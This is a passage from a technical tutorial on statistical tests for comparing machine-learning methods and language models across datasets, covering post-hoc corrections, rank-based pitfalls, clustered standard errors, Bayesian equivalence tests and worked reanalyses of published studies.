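A paper that proposes a method usually needs fewer comparisons, because it only has to compare that method with each of the others. Testing whether any of three tuned versions improves on plain C4.5 takes three comparisons instead of six, and with seven methods there would be six instead of 21. Demšar advises against testing all pairs when the question is about one method. The researcher has to name that method before seeing the scores, because picking the winner afterwards amounts to comparing every pair.

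The Bonferroni-Dunn test uses the same formula for the critical difference but with a smaller multiplier, 2.394, which gives 1.16 by Demšar's figures. C4.5+m+cf beats C4.5 by 1.179 ranks, which exceeds the critical difference, while C4.5+m beats it by 1.143, which is slightly too little.

**Holm's procedure** is more powerful and needs no extra assumptions. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. We stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat that comparison and all later ones as not significant. For the three comparisons with C4.5, Demšar divides each difference in average rank by its standard error, 0.488, to get *z*, then finds the p-value from the normal distribution.

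| Compared with C4.5 | Gap in rank | *z* | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 1.179 | 2.42 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m | 1.143 | 2.34 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| C4.5+cf | 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.607 | 0.050 |

Both versions that tune *m* now differ significantly from C4.5. The relaxed thresholds still control false alarms. If *m*₀ of the null hypotheses are true, the procedure is still dividing 0.05 by at least *m*₀ when it reaches the first of them, so a false alarm requires one of their p-values to fall below 0.05/*m*₀. The probability of that is at most 0.05, however the tests depend on one another.

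When all the pairs do matter, as in a review of existing methods, the correction can be made still less strict because some combinations of true and false hypotheses are impossible. For example, if A and B differ, a third method C cannot be equal to both. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, describe two procedures that use this fact. Shaffer's procedure divides 0.05 by the largest number of hypotheses that could still be true. With five methods there are ten pairs, and once one pair differs, at most six of the others can be equal, so the second threshold is 0.05/6 instead of Holm's 0.05/9. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every set of hypotheses that could be true together.

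García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets and applied four procedures to the same ten pairwise p-values. Four pairs differed significantly under Nemenyi's test, five under Holm's procedure, six under Shaffer's and eight under Bergmann-Hommel. The Bergmann-Hommel procedure becomes slow as the number of methods grows, with 21,146 sets to check for nine methods. García and Herrera advise against Nemenyi's test and strongly recommend Shaffer's procedure, which is slightly more difficult than Holm's.

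### How the other methods change the verdict

All the follow-up tests so far use average ranks, and a method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the table. If we delete C4.5+cf from Demšar's comparison, the scores of the other three methods stay the same, but their average ranks become 2.61 for C4.5, 1.75 for C4.5+m and 1.64 for C4.5+m+cf. The gap between C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf is 0.96, which exceeds the critical difference of 0.89 for three methods. The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level under the Nemenyi test, although it was not when C4.5+cf was included.

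This was the objection of Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* One of their examples has five methods with these accuracies on 20 datasets:

| Method | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

Methods A and B have the same average accuracy, and each beats the other on ten datasets by the same margin. A t-test, a sign test or a Wilcoxon test on these two alone gives a p-value of 1. But when all five methods are ranked together, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5. This exceeds the Bonferroni-corrected critical gap of 1.4, so the difference counts as significant. The average ranks differ because A also loses to C, D and E when it loses to B, while B still beats C when it loses to A.

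The same thing can happen without bad intent when researchers include weaker variants of their own method. Suppose a new method and a baseline each win on half the datasets, and three variants always rank just behind the new method. The new method then ranks first on half the datasets and second on the rest, while the baseline ranks first on half and fifth on the rest. The average rank is 1.5 for the new method and 3 for the baseline, although each wins equally often.

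Extra methods can also hide a real difference. In another of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, method B is better than A by 1.5 standard deviations, and the other three methods are much stronger than both. The strong methods don't affect the gap in rank between A and B, but they make the gap needed for significance √5 times larger. B has to win on all 20 datasets to be significantly better, and the power is 0.046, compared with 0.94 for a sign test.

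The problem also occurs in real results. Seven classifiers were scored on 54 datasets, and two of them, naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes, were compared in pools of four. The other two classifiers can be chosen in ten ways, and the difference was significant in seven of them. A Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for this pair, whichever classifiers are in the pool.

### Pairwise tests, with and without a correction

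Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which use only those two methods' scores, and then correcting for the number of pairs. The Wilcoxon test again relies on the symmetry assumption. The table shows Wilcoxon test results for the six pairs of C4.5 versions, leaving out datasets where the two scores are equal.

| Pair | Two-sided p-value | Holm's threshold | Shaffer's threshold |
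|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m and C4.5 | 0.0073 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+cf | 0.022 | 0.0125 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m and C4.5+cf | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+m | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| C4.5+cf and C4.5 | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure separates one pair of methods and Shaffer's separates two, while Nemenyi's test separates none. This result is fragile. If we split the two tied datasets between C4.5 and C4.5+m, as Demšar does, the smallest p-value rises from 0.0073 to 0.0085. That is above the first threshold of 0.0083, so both procedures stop without separating any pair.

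The result of the correction also depends on which other methods are compared. Without C4.5+cf there would be three pairs, Holm's thresholds would be 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, and C4.5+m+cf would be significantly better than C4.5. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, measured how often this happens with 23 methods for classifying time series, such as sensor readings, on 108 datasets. They fixed four of the methods and added every possible set of four of the others, 3,876 sets in all. Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction gave four different patterns of significance among the four fixed methods, in 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 of the sets.

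They object to such corrections for other reasons too. A researcher who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one can add methods to the comparison until the significance threshold is low enough. A proper correction would also have to count every variant the researcher tried and discarded, which nobody can do.

An alternative, the **Multi-Comparison Matrix**, has a row and a column for each method. Each cell contains the average difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For the time-series methods MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime, the cell gives an average difference of 0.0127 in accuracy, 60 wins, 12 ties and 36 losses for MultiROCKET, and a p-value of 0.0149. None of these numbers changes when someone adds a method. The matrix orders methods by average score instead of average rank, so adding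 a method doesn't change the order of the others either, but averaging scores assumes that they are comparable across datasets.

In the matrix for five methods, eight of the ten pairs have p-values below 0.05, while Holm's procedure would find six significant. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues encourage readers to treat the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of scores differ, not as a prediction about new datasets. Their position is consistent, but readers who look for the bold type that marks p-values below 0.05 will probably not read them that way. A matrix of all 24 methods in their collection would have 276 pairs, and if the methods were equally good, about 14 pairs would be bold by chance.

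Dependence on which other methods are compared is more serious with average ranks than with Holm's correction. Adding a method changes the evidence about a pair when the test uses average ranks, but with Holm's correction it changes only the significance threshold, not the pair's p-value. If a paper prints uncorrected p-values and the number of comparisons, readers can apply a correction for the comparisons that interest them. Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error without a Friedman test beforehand.

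### Large comparisons of tabular methods

Studies of methods for tabular data now routinely compare a dozen or more, and in several recent ones different tests gave different results. *Soft Learning* (2026) compared ten methods on 37 datasets. Its Nemenyi test, with a critical difference of 2.23 ranks, found no significant difference between the new method and four rivals. One-sided Wilcoxon tests found the new method significantly better than three of them (p = 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.005), but not significantly better than CatBoost (p = 0.064), a widely used method based on decision trees. Holm's correction for the nine comparisons would not change which differences are significant.

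*TabNSM* (2026) compared 37 models with the Nemenyi test on only five benchmarks. Two models' average ranks had to differ by at least 26.8 to be significantly different, and the largest possible difference was 36. The paper then ran 38 one-sided Wilcoxon tests on nine benchmarks, giving a model the worst rank wherever its result was missing, and reported a significant advantage over every baseline. With nine benchmarks, the smallest possible p-value for such a test is 1/512, or 0.0020. Holm's first threshold for 38 tests is 0.0013, so no result could have been significant after that correction. Giving missing results the worst rank also counts a baseline's missing results as wins for the new model.

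Erickson and colleagues instead rank methods by Elo rating in TabArena, which covers 16 models on 51 datasets. They set the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000 and calculate 95% intervals from 100 bootstrap rounds, so each end of an interval depends on the two or three most extreme rounds. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 94 biomedical datasets, uses the same reference rating and 200 resamples of the datasets. It also reports a significant Friedman test, but Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction did not separate most of the leading methods. A Friedman test on a pool that includes weak baselines will nearly always be significant, so a significant result is little evidence that the top methods differ.

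Elo ratings also depend on which methods are in the pool. When every method has a score on every dataset and we fit all the ratings together, the order of the ratings depends only on each method's total wins against the others, which also determine its average rank. In Benavoli and colleagues' example with five methods, B wins 50 of its 80 pairings and A wins 20, so B would get the higher rating although the two are tied head to head.

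*Beyond IID* is the largest of these comparisons, with 27 methods on 142 datasets. The methods are 11 models, most in several configurations, so some pairs compare a model with a differently tuned version of itself. After a Friedman test, the study ran Wilcoxon tests on all 351 pairs, and 260 remained significant after a Holm-Šidák correction, which the paper describes as not requiring independence.

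That description is not quite right, because the Šidák threshold is derived for independent tests. If each of *m* independent tests has a false-alarm rate *a*, the probability of no false alarm is (1 − *a*)ᵐ, and setting this to 0.95 gives *a* = 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*). For 351 tests this is 0.0001461, while Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0001425. Under the worst possible dependence, the Šidák threshold would give a family-wise error of 351 × 0.0001461, or 5.13%. The error stays within 5% for two-sided tests whose statistics are jointly normal, whatever their correlations, and Wilcoxon statistics from 142 datasets are close to jointly normal. The mistake in the description is therefore harmless, and Holm's ordinary procedure would avoid the issue with almost no loss of power.

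Dependence between the datasets matters much more, and neither correction deals with it. By the formula for a common correlation, an average correlation of only 0.02 between the differences on 142 datasets would make a paired *t* about twice as large as it should be. *TabOmics* (2026), which compares 15 models on 46 tasks in biology, explains that Holm's procedure corrects for the number of tests but not for related tasks. It reports its p-values as summaries of consistency, alongside win counts and median differences.

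### Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard gives each method a single rank, but the data are often consistent with several. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to turn pairwise tests into an interval for each rank. For example, in a comparison of ten methods, if three are significantly better than a given method and two are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is fourth to eighth.

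To get a 95% interval for one method, we run one-sided paired tests of whether each other method is better, with Holm's correction at the 0.025 level. We then do the same for whether each is worse. The table shows the result for the four versions of C4.5, using paired t-tests.

| Method | Average AUC | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 0.827 | none | C4.5 | 1 to 3 |
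| C4.5+m | 0.820 | none | C4.5 | 1 to 3 |
| C4.5+cf | 0.809 | none | none | 1 to 4 |
| C4.5 | 0.805 | C4.5+m, C4.5+m+cf | none | 3 to 4 |

The 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately. For it to cover all four at once, we have to treat the twelve one-sided tests as one family. The first threshold is then 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is above that, so every interval widens to 1 to 4. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend these wider intervals for anyone who will pick out methods after seeing the ranking.

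They applied the method to 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as an observation, each model's interval contained a single rank. When they treated each subject as an observation, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. Using prompt wordings as the observations gave nearly the same clear ranking as using every answer, so in this benchmark the models' order depends much more on the subject than on the wording.

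### Which method is most likely to win

Someone choosing a method may not need a full ranking. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, defines the best method as the one most likely to get the top score on a new dataset, and looks for the smallest group of methods that contains it with 95% confidence. With many datasets the rule is simple. If the leader has won a share *p* of the *N* datasets, we keep every method whose share is within

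2 × 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

of the leader's. He also derives a version that doesn't rely on large samples.

Painsky reanalysed a 2014 study that scored 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. Many of these were the same algorithm in different software, so he kept only the 36 written in R. Random forest won on 26% of the datasets, AdaBoost on 14% and the nearest-neighbour method on 8%. His procedure left two candidates, random forest and AdaBoost, whereas under the Nemenyi test 28 of the 36 were not significantly worse than the leader. On a different suite of 36 difficult datasets, where CatBoost and XGBoost each won 27% of the time, his procedure could not exclude any method.

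Among the C4.5 versions, thirteen datasets have no four-way tie. C4.5+m+cf has the top score on six of these, C4.5+m on four, C4.5 on two and C4.5+cf on one. The margin of 0.54 is larger than the leader's share of 0.46, so all four versions stay in the group. If the shares stayed the same, excluding C4.5+m would take about 160 datasets.

Counting only first places ignores how a method does when it doesn't win, so a method that always comes second would have a share of zero. A method's share also depends on which other methods are included, because two nearly identical methods split their wins. Painsky's removal of duplicate implementations was therefore necessary, and anyone who uses this approach has to decide which methods count as the same.

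## Using the test items and training runs inside each dataset

A paired test over datasets uses only one score difference per dataset, not the individual test items and training runs behind it. The p-value is still valid, but a difference measured on 164 items counts as much as one measured on 5,000, and the test can't identify which datasets have a real gain.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented example in which two language models, Galleon and Dreadnought, answer the same questions on three benchmarks covering maths problems, programming and school maths in several languages.

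| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | −3.1 | 2.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | −2.7 | 1.7 |

Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of the three benchmarks, but the only significant difference is Galleon's win on MATH. If we weight the benchmarks equally, Galleon is 1.1 points behind on average, with a standard error of 0.9 from the choice of questions. If we instead weight each benchmark by one over the squared standard error of its lead, Galleon is 1.3 points ahead, with a standard error of 0.6. This second estimate depends mostly on MATH, so it applies to benchmarks in general only if the true lead is the same on all of them.

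If the true lead varies between benchmarks with variance τ², the right weight for each benchmark is 1/(SE² + τ²). A standard estimate of τ from these three leads is 3.4 points, which makes the weights almost equal again and puts Galleon 0.8 points behind on average, with a standard error of 2.1. Three benchmarks are too few to estimate τ well. In general, the standard errors within datasets change the weights a lot when they differ and τ is small, but hardly at all when τ is larger than the errors.

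### Standard errors from test items

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. If *d* is the difference between two models' scores on one question, and both answer the same *n* questions, the paired standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*, as in the paired t-test. It is too small when questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage. Miller's clustered error allows for this by adding the products of the deviations of every two questions in the same cluster. The formula simplifies to

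SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ *T*²)

where *T* is the sum of the deviations *d* − *d̄* in one cluster, and we add up *T*² over all clusters. If the deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, they build up instead of cancelling, and *T*² is large. If each cluster holds one question, the formula is the ordinary one with *n* in place of *n* − 1.

The table shows both errors for single scores of Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has each question in ten languages. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise score.

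| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

A passage that is hard for both models increases the standard error of each model's score, but its effect partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The clustered standard error of a comparison therefore has to be computed from the differences between the two models' scores on each item.

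Language models' answers are also partly random, so a second attempt at a question may get a different score. Miller shows that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two attempts per question cuts the variance of the benchmark score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds in this case, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

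A paired test requires scores for individual questions. In a paper on *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published accuracies of nine language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. He had only the averages, so he had to use an unpaired test, with Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas notes that a paired test could only have reduced the number of non-significant gaps. If the answers of the two models in each pair had a correlation of 0.3, which is typical for questions, all three gaps would be significant.

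### A mixed model for questions and clusters

Miller's formulas compare two models at a time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes one model for any number of them:

score = overall average + model effect + cluster effect + question effect + noise

This is a **mixed model**, because it treats the model effects as fixed quantities to estimate and the cluster and question effects as random draws. With two models and no clusters, its *F* statistic is the square of the paired *t*. With clusters, its standard error for a single score matches Miller's, provided that all pairs of questions within a cluster are equally correlated.

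Mandujano Reyes also presents Miller's clustered error for a difference as a special case, but the equation doesn't support that. The cluster effect is the same for both models, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. What remains is the ordinary paired error, with no allowance for clusters. To recover Miller's formula, we have to add a term for how much each model does better or worse than usual on each cluster. If this term has variance ω², the noise has variance *s*², and *C* clusters of equal size hold *n* questions in total, the variance of the difference is

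2ω²/*C* + 2*s*²/*n*

If the clusters are datasets, 2ω² is the variance τ² of the true gain across datasets. Leaving out the extra term means assuming that τ is zero, so the p-value applies only to the datasets in the suite.

In his example, six language models of about 7 billion parameters answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%.

| Analysis | Standard error of a difference (points) |
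|---|---|
| Mixed model with a subject effect only | 1.57 |
| Mixed model with subject and question effects | 1.30 |
| Paired test | 1.28 |

The first version is close to an unpaired test, because only the question effect pairs the two models' answers. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before any correction, three after Holm's correction of the paired tests, and two under the full mixed model. The third pair narrowly missed significance under the mixed model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033. All these results treat the 14 subjects as fixed. In Neuhof and Benjamini's study, rank intervals overlapped once subjects became the observations, which suggests that adding a model-by-subject term would increase the standard errors.

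Mixed models can also fail without warning. In one of his simulations with weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, the software estimated both random effects as zero, so the model reduced to an ordinary analysis that ignored clustering.

### Resampling datasets and items

The bootstrap can handle the same two levels without a formula. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, divide the variation in a benchmark score into three parts: between languages or datasets, between training runs or repeated answers, and between resampled test sets. One of their examples is a suite of 61 datasets in 51 languages for finding names in text. For each model and dataset, they had ten training runs and resampled the test set 100 times, which gave 1,000 replicate scores.

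Scores had standard deviations of 6 to 14 points between datasets, but mostly 0.6 to 1.6 points between runs or resampled test sets. Some of the variation between datasets comes from some datasets being harder for every model, and this part cancels when we compare two models.

To compare models, they drew one replicate score per dataset at random, averaged the scores over the suite and repeated this 5,000 times. They divided the average difference between two models by its standard deviation over the draws, which gives a ratio similar to a *t*-statistic. In a second version, each draw used only 10 of the 61 datasets, to include variation between datasets. The table shows three comparisons of multilingual models.

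| Comparison | Difference (points) | Ratio, all 61 datasets | Ratio, 10 datasets at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 trained on all the data, against one dataset at a time | 2.01 | 3.97 | 1.35 |
| Glot500 against XLM-R, both trained on all the data | 0.79 | 2.43 | 1.15 |
| Glot500 against mBERT, both trained on all the data | 12.24 | 41.70 | 3.61 |

Much of the drop in the ratios, which Sälevä and colleagues take as a sign that fixed suites make researchers too confident, comes from averaging over 10 datasets instead of 61. That change divides such a ratio by about 2.5 even if the gain is the same on every dataset, which would take 3.97 down to 1.6. The drop is much larger only in the last row, so the gain there must vary a great deal between datasets. A fairer check draws 61 datasets with replacement each time.

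Sälevä and colleagues drew each model's replicate scores independently, which loses the pairing by item. Using the same resampled items for both models keeps it. Resampling datasets and then items within them also counts the item noise twice. The observed differences already have variance τ² + σ², where σ² is the noise variance within datasets, so resampling datasets alone gives the average difference a variance of about (τ² + σ²)/*N*. Resampling the items as well raises this to about (τ² + 2σ²)/*N*. For a claim about new datasets, the simple bootstrap over the *N* differences is therefore enough, and resampling items is useful mainly for finding out where the noise comes from.

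### More splits inside a dataset

Repeated train/test splits also make each dataset's score more precise. Eve and colleagues measure the benefit as a **sample gain**, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an equally precise score. Measuring it requires the true score of each trained model, so they built small experiments from very large datasets. They used one part of the data for the repeated splits, another to measure how the noise of a single split shrinks as its test set grows, and a third, much larger part to score each model almost exactly.

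In simulated regression problems with 1,000 training examples, 200 splits gave these gains:

| Learning algorithm | Sample gain after 200 splits |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 10 |
| Random features | 15 |

Their approximate formula for the gain from *K* splits explains the pattern:

gain ≈ *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ω)

Here ω, the redundancy, is the share of the data in each test set times the correlation between two trained models' errors on the same items. Ridge regression learns almost the same function from every split, so the correlation is close to 1 and ω is close to the test share of 0.2. The formula then predicts a gain of 4.2 after 20 splits, and the measured gain was 4.1. If the correlation is only 0.25, as might happen with a network that learns something different each time, the predicted gain is 10. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation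 amounts to setting the correlation to 1 for every algorithm, which limits the gain to 5 for a test share of 0.2.

The redundancy can be calculated after three splits and needs no extra data. Its rank correlation with the gain was −0.81 across 663 simulated settings and −0.90 across 36 settings with tissue scans. Eve and colleagues suggest stopping early when the redundancy is high.

Using more splits also helped to rank two methods correctly. XLM-RoBERTa usually beat BERT but sometimes failed to learn, and the averages correctly ranked BERT first in 56% of experiments with 20 splits, compared with 24% with a single split. Significance tests within one cross-validation run detected real differences much less often than the averages ranked the methods correctly, and adding splits did not change this.

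Across a suite of datasets, extra splits reduce σ² but not τ². If σ² and τ² are equal and using 20 splits divides σ² by 11, the variance of each dataset's difference between methods falls from 2τ² to about 1.09τ².

### Better, practically equivalent or worse

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue that machine learning should replace significance tests with Bayesian ones. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior distribution for the gain with the data to get a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the gain lies in any range. They define a **region of practical equivalence**, a range of differences judged too small to matter, as one point of accuracy either side of zero. The probabilities that the gain lies above, within or below this region are the probabilities that the new method is better, practically equivalent or worse.

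With a flat prior, the posterior for the average gain is a t-distribution centred on *d̄*, with the same standard error and degrees of freedom as the paired t-test. We can therefore calculate the three probabilities for Demšar's fourteen datasets from the numbers we already have. The table shows these probabilities for regions of different widths.

| Region of practical equivalence (AUC) | Better | Equivalent | Worse |
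|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | – | 0.007 |
| ±0.005 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| ±0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 | < 0.001 |
| ±0.02 | 0.21 | 0.79 | < 0.001 |

Every row uses the same data, but the conclusion changes with the width, from a clear win for C4.5+m to probable equivalence. Someone who chooses the width after seeing the results can therefore choose the conclusion. The width also needs a practical justification, and the same width may not suit every dataset.

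Benavoli and colleagues propose two tests for a suite. The first, a Bayesian signed-rank test, uses one difference per dataset. It gives the datasets random weights and calculates the weighted share of pairs of datasets whose average difference is above the region, inside it or below it. It repeats this 150,000 times, and the probability of "better" is the fraction of repetitions in which the share above the region is the largest. For Demšar's datasets and a region of ±0.01, 116 of the 196 ordered pairs average above the region and the other 80 fall inside it. By a normal approximation, the probability of "better" would be about two thirds. This is lower than the 0.83 in the table because the test depends on typical pairs of datasets instead of the overall average.

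The second test is a hierarchical model that uses every fold of every cross-validation. It gives each dataset its own true gain and its own amount of noise, and sets the correlation between folds by Nadeau and Bengio's rule, because that correlation can't be estimated from the data. The model assumes that the true gains come from one t-distribution, whose heavy tails allow for unusual datasets. This shared distribution pulls the estimated gains of noisy datasets towards the overall average and lets the model predict the gain on a new dataset. Benavoli and colleagues prefer this test, although it takes about three minutes on their data, compared with less than a second for the signed-rank test.

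They applied both tests to five classifiers on 54 datasets, each with ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation. For four of the ten pairs of classifiers, the table gives the probabilities that the first is better, that the two are equivalent and that the second is better.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | Bayesian signed-rank | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | < 0.001 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.28 / 0.72 |
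| J48 and grafted J48 | < 0.001 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.00 / 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| AODE and J48 | 0.08 | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.03 |

The middle two rows best support the approach. The difference between the two versions of the J48 decision tree is statistically significant but too small to matter. The large p-value for AODE and hidden naive Bayes can't show that they are equivalent, but the Bayesian tests can. Benavoli and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two Bayesian tests in the last row to noise within the datasets, which only the hierarchical model takes into account. They also write that AODE beats naive Bayes in "almost 100%" of cases under the hierarchical model, but their table lists 0.72.

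A confidence interval offers some of the same benefits. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the methods are practically equivalent. If it lies entirely above the region, the new method is better by a margin that matters. For Demšar's datasets, the interval from 0.004 to 0.027 crosses the edge of a ±0.01 region, so neither conclusion follows.

### Seven datasets with ten splits each

In *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, Koloski, Margeloiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural networks learn better from tables when a language model first encodes each column as text. They trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, with ten random splits each. The table shows the accuracy gains from their published averages, then the results of a paired t-test and the probabilities for a region of ±1 point, calculated as for Demšar's datasets.

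| Dataset | ResNet | MLP | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | −0.80 | −1.11 | −0.80 |
| Credit-g | +3.50 | +4.20 | +0.26 |
| Bank marketing | +0.36 | +1.68 | +1.19 |
| Diabetes | +0.98 | +4.48 | +6.26 |
| Heart | −1.54 | +3.74 | +2.09 |
| Hepatitis | +3.19 | +1.49 | +1.71 |
| Student performance | +1.14 | +1.82 | +2.72 |
| **Average** | **+0.98** | **+2.33** | **+1.92** |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
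| Better / equivalent / worse | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.15 / 0.01 |

For ResNet, the p-value of 0.22 is inconclusive, and a gain of more than one point is about as probable as practical equivalence. Koloski and colleagues report an average gain of 3.05 points for the FT-Transformer, but their seven rows average 1.92.

On credit-g, the MLP without the language model averaged 70.00% over the ten splits, with a standard deviation of 0.00. Each test set had the same mix of classes, so the network almost certainly predicted the more common class for every example. The 4.20-point gain from adding the language model is therefore over a network that had learned nothing, and different training settings might be enough to give a fairer baseline.

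### Combining one test per dataset

Another way to use the items is to run a test on each dataset and combine the results. For right-or-wrong scores, the usual choice is McNemar's test. If *b* items are right only under the new method and *c* only under the baseline, the statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

With few such items, an exact calculation based on coin tosses is safer, and Chandrahas's library uses it below 25.

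There are several ways to combine the tests, and they weight the datasets differently. We can add up *b* and *c* over the suite and run one McNemar test, which gives most weight to datasets with many disagreements. **Stouffer's method** adds the *z* values of the *k* datasets and divides by √*k*, so each dataset has equal weight. **Fisher's method** adds up −2 ln *p* over the datasets and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. An invented example shows how far apart the results can be:

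| Dataset | Only new method right | Only baseline right | *z* | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 15 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| Second | 25 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Third | 400 | 430 | −1.04 | 0.85 |
| **Pooled counts** | **455** | **465** | **−0.33** | **0.63** |
| **Stouffer** | | | **1.12** | **0.13** |
| **Fisher** | | | | **0.06** |

Fisher's method is more sensitive than Stouffer's to a single strong result. One-sided p-values of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0.002 by Fisher's method and to 0.016 by Stouffer's. Both methods test the null hypothesis that the new method has no advantage on any dataset, so a small combined p-value may mean only that it is better on at least one. Neither method accounts for how much the gain varies between datasets, so neither supports a claim about new datasets.

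### Nineteen changes to the transformer

Stouffer's method also assumes that the tests are independent. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it on twelve tasks in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* and described it as conservative (too cautious) when tasks are positively correlated.

Their study tested 19 published changes to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change, using the same data and settings, and averaged its accuracy over twelve benchmarks. They trained the baseline and two promising variants, Softpick and QK-Norm, three times each with different random seeds, and the other variants once. They judged each variant by dividing its gain by 0.208 points, the standard deviation of the three baseline runs, and looking up the result in a normal distribution.

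That calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact and ignores the noise in the baseline's average. The last column of the table corrects both problems, using a t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Both p-value columns include a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests.

| Change | Gain (points) | Published p-value | Corrected for three baseline runs |
|---|---|---|---|
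| Softpick | +0.93 | 0.00015 | 1 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | 0.027 | 1 |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | 0.23 | 1 |
| LayerScale | −0.91 | 0.00018 | 1 |
| HyperConnections | −2.03 | < 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| AttnRes | −6.11 | < 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| SSMax | −6.21 | < 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | < 0.0001 | 0.004 |

The correction strengthens Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that most changes don't help. After it, their two significant gains are no longer significant, but their three largest declines still are. The sigmoid result also shows why they scored the models on benchmarks. The sigmoid model's training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's.

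They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three failed to train, including HybridNorm, which broke down with all three seeds. The seven promising variants that finished all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run would have made every variant look better. The seven also ranked differently at the two sizes, with a rank correlation of −0.27.

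For the Stouffer test, Zhao and colleagues ran a one-sided Welch's test on each task, comparing three runs with three. The combined *Z* was 2.85 for Softpick and 2.68 for QK-Norm. To check whether correlation makes this too cautious, suppose that each of the *k* values of *z* has variance 1 and that every two of them have correlation *r*. By the formula for a common correlation between datasets, their average has variance (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. *Z* is this average multiplied by √*k*, so

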